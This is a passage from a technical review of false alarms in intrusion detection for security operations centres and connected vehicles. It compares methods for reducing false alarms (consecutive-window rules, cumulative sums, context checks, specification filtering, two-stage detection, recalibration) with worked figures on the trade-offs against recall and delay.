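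Benign triggers are false positives under the usual definition because no attack occurred, but a more accurate sensor would not prevent them. A car that flags diagnostic messages during a garage visit has much the same problem, and the remedy is to give the detector data showing that the car is in a garage.

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed staff at security operations centres for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*. The staff did not consider false positives a major problem, although they did complain about the volume of alerts. The distinction may also explain this contrary finding, since people who don't count benign triggers as false can consistently hold both views.

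Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at an American supercomputing centre with a security team of nine. About 49 percent were benign triggers, at least 27 percent were failed attacks, and only 0.01 percent were connected with successful attacks. The team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. If its members had shared them equally and each read for eight hours a day, they would have had between 2 and 11 seconds per alert.

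The analysts still noticed attacks. The centre detected 66 percent of successful attacks against it on the same day, according to records of 227 attacks over 20 years. This does not prove that the analysts handled the alerts well, because they also had other sources of information. Of the 11 successful attacks during the period covered by the alert data, 4 could not have been found from the network alerts. The results also come from a single research centre with an unusually open network.

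Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre six cases based on real alarms from that centre. The analysts had to decide whether each alarm was true or false and explain why in their own words. They were right 83 percent of the time, but only 39 percent of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted how good the explanations were. An analyst who dismisses a false alarm for the wrong reason may dismiss a real one next time, though the study did not test that.

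Analysts may also have reasons to forward alarms they doubt. Some analysts Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed worked for outside firms and said these firms report many doubtful alarms to customers for fear of fines or looking incompetent. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on writing better detection rules, cites research that traces much of the unnecessary work to unspecific rules. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) attributes alert fatigue to the conflict between rules designed for high recall and the limited number of alarms analysts can handle.

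### Centres that monitor vehicle fleets

Vehicle makers face a similar conflict, because they have a legal duty to look for attacks. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which comes from the UN's economic commission for Europe, covers cars, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles that contain at least one electronic control unit. To get a new type of vehicle approved, a maker has to show that it can meet several requirements:

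- It monitors continually for attacks, threats and vulnerabilities, including in vehicles already on the road.
- It can detect them from vehicle data and logs, while respecting the privacy of owners and drivers.
- It deals with those that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe".
- It reports the results to the authorities at least once a year, including information on new attacks.

The authorities can withdraw a maker's certificate if its reports or responses are inadequate. The paragraphs on monitoring and reporting set no limit on false alarms and no minimum recall. A maker could therefore have trouble with the regulator if it misses attacks, while too many false alarms mainly create work for its own staff.

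Mayer, Volkersdorfer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Vehicle Security Operations Center for Cooperative, Connected and Automated Mobility* that the regulation does not explicitly require a dedicated monitoring centre. They designed one and evaluated it against 14 criteria, such as reaction time, coverage and privacy, but did not include the number of false alarms. The centre does not receive events in real time, which they consider acceptable because people verify its decisions anyway. That delay is reasonable for closing a security hole in a server, but too long for deciding whether a car should brake.

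Little public data exists on how many alarms such centres receive or how long each takes to check. Häckel and colleagues found so little realistic fleet data that they had to simulate the logs for their own cloud defence centre. They suggest that each car combine evidence from several security sensors and filter it before sending anything, which would reduce false alarms and mobile data costs. VicOne, which sells vehicle security products and so has a commercial interest in the claim, says that monitoring teams already receive too many alerts.

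As a rough comparison, the ACC detector's 50 million false alarms a day in a fleet of 100,000 cars would be more than 370 times the highest daily figure that Yang, Chen and colleagues report for the supercomputing centre. Software could merge many of them, but if even 1 percent remained, nine people could not check them all.

### Vehicles without a driver

A driverless car that acts on its own alarms does not respond more slowly or less often after many false ones, because its program responds to each in the same way. But people may supervise the car remotely, and they can lose trust in the alarms as drivers do.

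Operators of simulated drones are a closer comparison than drivers for people who supervise robotaxis. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eye movements of operators flying missions with aids that were 60 percent reliable. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the operators' attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks. If the same happens to someone supervising ten robotaxis, false alarms from one car could make that person slower to notice trouble in the other nine.

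A remote operator also can't feel the car brake and sees only what its cameras and sensors transmit, so more of the alarms may seem random. Lees and Lee's results suggest sending the operator the video and the reading that set off each alarm. But extra data may not be enough. Some analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study complained of missing information even though they had all the necessary tools.

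Hesitation could matter even when the operator makes the right decision. In the gauge experiment, false alarms added 1.28 seconds to the response to a real alarm, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 38 metres in that time. This delay would add to any wait for a free operator, such as the waits during the San Francisco power cut.

Fleet operators could also switch off the automatic response, as Target did. After enough needless stops, an engineer might do this for every car at once. The whole fleet would then have no automatic defence, even if the detector still caught every attack, whereas a driver who ignores alarms leaves only one car unprotected.

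## Tests of methods for cutting false alarms without losing attacks

Operators would have less reason to switch off an automatic response if false alarms were rarer. Researchers have tested several ways to reduce false alarms, but most slow detection or miss some attacks.

### Requiring repeated alarms

A car could respond only when the detector flags several windows in a row. Suppose the ACC detector flags 28 percent of normal 2-second windows, or 504 an hour, and its errors are independent. If the car waits for five flagged windows in a row, the driver gets about 2.2 false alarms an hour (1,800 × 0.72 × 0.28⁵, where 0.72 is the chance that the window before the run is unflagged).

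| Flagged windows required in a row | False alarms per hour | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 2 s |
| 2 | 102 | 4 s |
| 3 | 28 | 6 s |
| 4 | 8 | 8 s |
| 5 | 2.2 | 10 s |
| 6 | 0.6 | 12 s |

Each extra consecutive window required for an alarm adds two seconds of delay and makes false alarms 3.6 times rarer. Five windows take ten seconds, and a car moving at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres in that time. Requiring five also misses most attacks shorter than ten seconds, and an attacker who knows the rule can pause every eight seconds to avoid five flagged windows in a row. If the detector caught only 90 percent of attacked windows, it would take about 14 seconds on average to flag five in a row.

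Requiring five flagged windows in a row helps much less if the errors are correlated. Suppose 20 of every 100 drivers have an unusual but honest style, such as following closely and braking late, and the detector flags 90 percent of their windows. It flags 12.5 percent of everyone else's, so the average is still 28 percent. Under the five-window rule, an ordinary driver gets one false alarm every 21 hours. An unusual driver gets 106 an hour, and the alarm is on 59 percent of the time. If one flagged window were enough, the unusual driver would get 162 an hour. The average over all drivers under the five-window rule is 21 an hour, about ten times as many as with independent errors. Requiring ten windows in a row would still leave the unusual drivers with 63 false alarms an hour.

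Li and colleagues do not report whether the false alarms in their simulation came in runs, so the benefit for their detector could be anywhere between these cases, or smaller than in either.

### Adding up evidence

The running total that Urbina and colleagues tested in a water plant is a cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations and raises an alarm when their sum passes a threshold. If an attack raises the deviations by a steady amount, the delay before the alarm is roughly the threshold divided by the amount each reading adds to the total. Doubling the threshold doubles this delay but usually cuts the false alarm rate to far less than half.

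A cumulative-sum test can also use a detector's yes-or-no answers. The standard version adds log(r/f) for a flagged window and log((1 − r)/(1 − f)) for an unflagged one, where r is the recall and f the false-positive rate. With a recall of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 28 percent, a flagged window adds 1.26 and an unflagged one subtracts 4.28. One unflagged window cancels more than three flagged ones, so the test behaves much like the rule that requires a run of flagged windows. Adding up the detector's scores should work better, because a score far above the threshold then counts for more than one just above it.

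*Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) measured the trade-off for ships, which broadcast their identity and position by radio. The detector recognises individual transmitters by small differences in their signals and judges 50 transmissions at a time. At a low threshold, it raised a false alarm in 13.8 percent of genuine trials and typically needed 5.8 transmissions to detect an unknown transmitter. At a middle threshold, false alarms fell to 5.1 percent and the delay rose to 16.4 transmissions, or between half a minute and three minutes. At a high threshold, false alarms fell to 1.0 percent, but the detector missed 37 percent of unknown transmitters.

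The paper also compared the cumulative sum with a detector that judges each transmission separately. When both raised false alarms in 5 percent of genuine trials, the cumulative sum caught 85.3 percent of unknown transmitters and the simpler detector caught 65.9 percent. However, the cumulative sum's half-minute delay would be far too long for a car's brakes.

Cutting false alarms without losing attacks depends on how well the detector predicts normal behaviour. Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues (2024) compared their detector, AVMON, with SAVIOR, an earlier detector that applies a cumulative-sum test to the difference between predicted and actual sensor readings. AVMON tunes the prediction to the individual vehicle, uses a neural network to correct the remaining errors, and gives recent errors more weight than old ones. On a closed track, the tuning and the network reduced the average position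 error from 1.77 to 0.16 metres.

In tests with a small drone, AVMON detected nearly all attacks with a false-positive rate below 1 percent, while SAVIOR needed a rate above 30 percent to detect as many. AVMON was also 0.6 seconds faster on average, so better prediction can reduce false alarms without adding delay. But the tests used only simulators, a drone and a radio-controlled model car. Abdo and colleagues also acknowledge that accuracy may drop in conditions missing from the training data.

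An unusual driver can be an even bigger problem for a cumulative sum than for a single threshold. In the earlier example of a running total, the usual difference was 1, the test subtracted an allowance of 1.5 from each difference, and the alarm sounded above 4.5. If an honest driver's usual difference is 1.7, each reading adds 0.2 to the total and the alarm sounds at the 23rd reading, which takes less than a second at 30 readings a second. A detector that responds only to single differences above 3 would never flag this driver.

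*Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) compared a detector that evaluates a window of readings with a cumulative-sum test designed for the fastest possible detection. The window-based detector was more accurate, and the paper warns that the cumulative-sum test could do even worse if the noise does not follow the normal distribution the test assumes.

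### Checking the context

A camera can distinguish a car cutting in from a falsified gap reading, because only a real cut-in puts a new car in the image.

RAIDS, a road context-aware intrusion detection system for self-driving cars, applies this idea to the CAN bus. A small machine-learning model extracts features of the road from camera images and distance readings, and the detector checks whether the CAN frames are consistent with that road. For example, a command to steer sharply left is normal in a left-hand bend but suspicious on a straight road, and a detector that reads only the frames would have to accept the command in both cases or flag it in both.

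*Context-Aware Anomaly Detection Using Vehicle Dynamics* (Chen, Shin and Dadras, 2024) uses the physics of the car's motion as context for detecting anomalies. In more than 87,000 test cases, the detector had a recall above 96 percent and a false-positive rate below 0.5 percent. When the car's motion departed from its normal pattern by 0.07 g (0.69 metres per second squared), the detector identified the faulty group of data more than 95 percent of the time.

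These scores are much better than the ACC detector's, but the tests used different data and attacks. If each case were a 2-second window, a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent would still mean nine an hour. If 1 in 10,000 cases were an attack, about 1 alarm in 53 would be real.

CAHOOTv2, a detector by Micale, Matteucci and colleagues (2024), addresses unusual drivers more directly. It learns a driver's habits from steering, acceleration and braking, and also collects information about the surroundings. A driver who always brakes late could then look normal in their own car but might set off alarms in a borrowed one.

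Context also gives an attacker another target. *Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles* (2026), a survey, describes a car whose camera detects a stop sign where radio messages indicate no junction. The car runs a further check, since someone may have altered the sign to fool the camera. This is sensible, because the disagreement alone doesn't show which source is wrong. An old map or a temporary sign at roadworks would also cause a disagreement.

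A detector can also learn which signals normally change together. *ATHENA* (2025) extracts such rules from CAN recordings and warns that rules that held only by chance cause many false alarms. It therefore requires a minimum amount of supporting data for each rule. This minimum is hardest to meet for events that are rare in the recording, such as changes in brake pedal angle, which occur in only 10 percent of the time steps in the paper's example.

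### Checking against a specification

Engineers can avoid chance rules by writing down what normal traffic must look like. Meyer and colleagues do this for an in-car Ethernet network, using a standard feature called stream filtering and policing. Each network switch checks an incoming frame in three steps:

1. A filter identifies the stream the frame belongs to, such as radar messages to the collision-avoidance unit. The switch drops frames that belong to no known stream.
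2. A gate opens only at the times when that stream may send, and the switch drops frames that arrive while it is closed.
3. A meter checks limits such as frame size and bandwidth.

Every dropped frame counts as an alarm. The argument for perfect precision is that normal traffic never breaks rules that are correct and allow for the worst case, including the burst of messages during a crash.

In a simulation based on a real car's network plan, the filters dropped none of about 3.2 million normal frames. But the test covered only 100 seconds, in ten runs of ten seconds each, so the 95 percent upper limit on the false alarm rate is 108 an hour. The case for zero false alarms therefore depends far more on the argument from the filters' design than on the test. A mistake in the rules would do immediate harm, because the switch would drop genuine messages.

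Recall varies much more. The table shows results for an attacker who controls a device's software but whose frames still pass through the device's normal scheduling.

| Attack | Timed control messages | Camera-like data stream | CAN messages sent over Ethernet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove frames | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add frames | 0.72 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Change frames | 0.81 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Reorder frames | 0 | 0 | 0 |
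| Delay frames | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting missing frames as well raised recall for removed control messages to 1.0, still without false alarms. Recall was also higher when the attacker bypassed the device's scheduling, at between 0.92 and 0.98 for added frames in all three kinds of traffic.

The scores for changed frames are misleadingly high because most of those frames also differed in length. A false speed in a frame of the right length, sent at the right time, would pass all three checks. Stream filtering would therefore miss falsified gap readings like those in the ACC simulations if the attacker kept the normal format and timing.

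A carmaker could also specify how its own ACC should respond to a given set of readings. Any acceleration that the controller could not have chosen would then count as a violation, similar to how TRACER sets its limits. This would detect an attack on the acceleration itself, but not false readings that the controller responds to correctly.

### Using stages

A sensitive detector can pass its alarms to a stricter check. If the two make independent errors, their recalls multiply, and so do their false-positive rates. *Agentic Security* (2026), which concerns automated security testing of software, gives an example with a base rate of 5 percent. The first stage has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 30 percent, and the second has a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 10 percent. Together they have a recall of 0.77 and a false-positive rate of 3 percent, and precision rises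 from 0.14 with the first stage alone to 0.57 with both.

If the ACC detector passed its alarms to a second check with a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the combined false-positive rate would be 0.28 percent, or five flagged windows an hour instead of 504. The gain disappears if both stages fail on the same inputs. *Agentic Security* therefore recommends that the second stage use a different kind of evidence from the first. A camera check would qualify, but a second neural network trained on the same simulated traffic probably would not.

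The second stage still has to examine more than a quarter of all driving. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) reports the same problem in a textile factory. Its first stage, which played the same role as the ACC detector, had perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 49 percent. It forwarded 53 percent of the images, and 85 percent of those showed no defect. The two-stage design saved only 5.1 percent of the computation. The paper estimates that it would save 44.6 percent if the first stage had a false-positive rate of about 1 percent and still missed no defects.

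Filtering in stages has worked well on computer logs. In a two-day test in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), simple detectors reduced 422,509 events a day to 4,732 signals. Software combined these into 85 alerts for a language model to judge and sent 21 rare, severe signals straight to the analysts. The analysts received 42 to 47 alerts a day, of which only 2 or 3 were false. One language model took 0.9 seconds per alert and another took 6.1, which is fast for an analyst but slow for a car. In a separate test, late and lost data reduced the recall of one method of combining signals from 0.62 to 0.58 and doubled its typical delay to 5.3 seconds.

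*CANMentor* limits such delays with a deadline. When the car's own detector has low confidence about a window, the car alters the window to protect the driver's privacy, then sends it to a larger model in the cloud. If the answer arrives too late, the car keeps its own detector's classification.

Some two-stage detectors use the second stage to identify the type of attack. Devika S, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *FAST-IDS*, built one for messages between vehicles and tested it on the extended VeReMi data. The first stage catches 92.8 percent of false data, and the second sorts flagged data into 19 known types of attack with 97.8 percent accuracy. Knowing the type may help in choosing a response, but sorting removes false alarms only if the second stage can also label data as normal.

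The best evidence from a real car comes from Häckel and colleagues' prototype. Two detectors monitored the same two traffic flows at different switches during eight hours of normal operation. One raised seven false alarms and the other none, so requiring both to raise an alarm would have removed all seven. During the 134-second flooding attack, the detectors flagged 955 and 1,274 of about 1,340 intervals. Both must therefore have flagged at least 889 of the same intervals, or 66 percent, which is more than enough to detect the attack. But eight hours is too short to show that false alarms are rare enough, because Häckel and colleagues consider even one false driver notification a month unacceptable. They conclude that reducing false alarms matters more than reducing misses.

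A car can also respond more strongly as an attack becomes more likely. If errors are independent and an attack is under way 1 time in 10,000, the probability of an attack is about 1 in 2,800 after one flagged window, 5.5 percent after five in a row and 73 percent after eight. The car might widen its gap slightly after the first flagged window and brake only after the eighth, using the cost rule to set the probability required for each response. If errors are correlated, a long run of flagged windows is much weaker evidence, and these probabilities would be too high.

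*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* models a computer system with few hackers among many honest users and calculates how long to wait before acting on an alarm. Acting at once means responding to many false alarms, but waiting gives a real hacker more time. Because the best policy is hard to implement, the paper also derives a simpler, short-sighted one. In simulations, the simpler policy did better than common policies, including "m-strike" rules, which act after a fixed number of alarms.

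The method suits decisions that can wait, such as whether to revoke a vehicle's credentials. It is less useful for braking, where a delay of a few seconds may use up the whole gap to the car ahead.

### Recalibrating on normal driving

A carmaker can also record attack-free driving in each vehicle type and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of normal windows exceeds it. A small share requires a lot of data. At a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, 10,000 normal two-second windows, or 5.6 hours of driving, would contain one false alarm on average. An estimate based on 100 false alarms would take about 556 hours of driving, and more if the alarms came in clusters. A higher threshold adds no fixed delay, but weak attacks may take longer to detect or go unnoticed.

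*CANMentor* shows how much normal training data can matter, although it retrained its detectors rather than just moving a threshold. The researchers divided the ROAD recordings among five simulated vehicles with different mixes of normal and attack data. The detector for the vehicle with few normal windows in its training data wrongly flagged 73 percent of normal test windows. After it was trained on a cloud model's outputs for further data, the rate fell to about 6 percent, and recall stayed above 0.99 for every attack type.

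That is a large improvement, but each window contains only 64 frames. At 2,000 frames a second, with no overlap between windows, a rate of 6 percent would produce nearly two false alarms every second. The lowest rate among the retrained vehicles, about 0.2 percent, would still produce roughly 260 an hour. All the data came from one real car, so the test does not show how well the method works across car models.

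Some detectors adjust their alarm threshold while they run. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), a paper on groups of interacting software agents, describes a rule meant to keep the alarm rate at a chosen level. Such a rule has to raise the threshold after an alarm and lower it slightly otherwise, although the paper's printed formula does the reverse. In a car, the rule could adapt to snow or a new driver, but a long attack would also raise the threshold until alarms became rare again. Updating the threshold only from driving that engineers have checked would be slower but safer.

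### The methods side by side

| Method | False alarms | Recall | Delay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five flagged windows in a row | 2 an hour with independent errors, 21 with some unusual drivers | Misses most attacks under 10 s | 10 s instead of 2 s | Calculation only |
| Cumulative sum | 5% of ship trials | 85%, against 66% for single readings | Typically 16 transmissions | Fair for ships, little for full-size cars |
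| Context | Below 0.5% of test cases | Above 96% | Depends on the check | Many test cases, but little on long-term false alarms |
| Specification | None if the rules are complete | 0 to 1, depending on the attack | Very short at the switch | Strong design argument, short simulation |
| Two stages | Rates multiply if errors are independent | Recalls multiply too | Adds the time of the second check | Good for computer logs, eight hours in one car |
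| Recalibration or retraining | From 73% to 6% of normal windows in one case | Above 0.99 in that case | No fixed waiting period | Recordings from one car |

Recalibration also reduces the drawbacks of the other methods, such as delayed alarms. With a false-positive rate of 28 percent and independent errors, the ACC detector would need seven flagged windows in a row, or 14 seconds, to limit false alarms to about one every six hours. If recalibration lowered the rate to 1 percent, two windows, or four seconds, would be enough. Li and colleagues could test this with their existing simulation by raising the threshold and reporting how many attacks the detector then misses.
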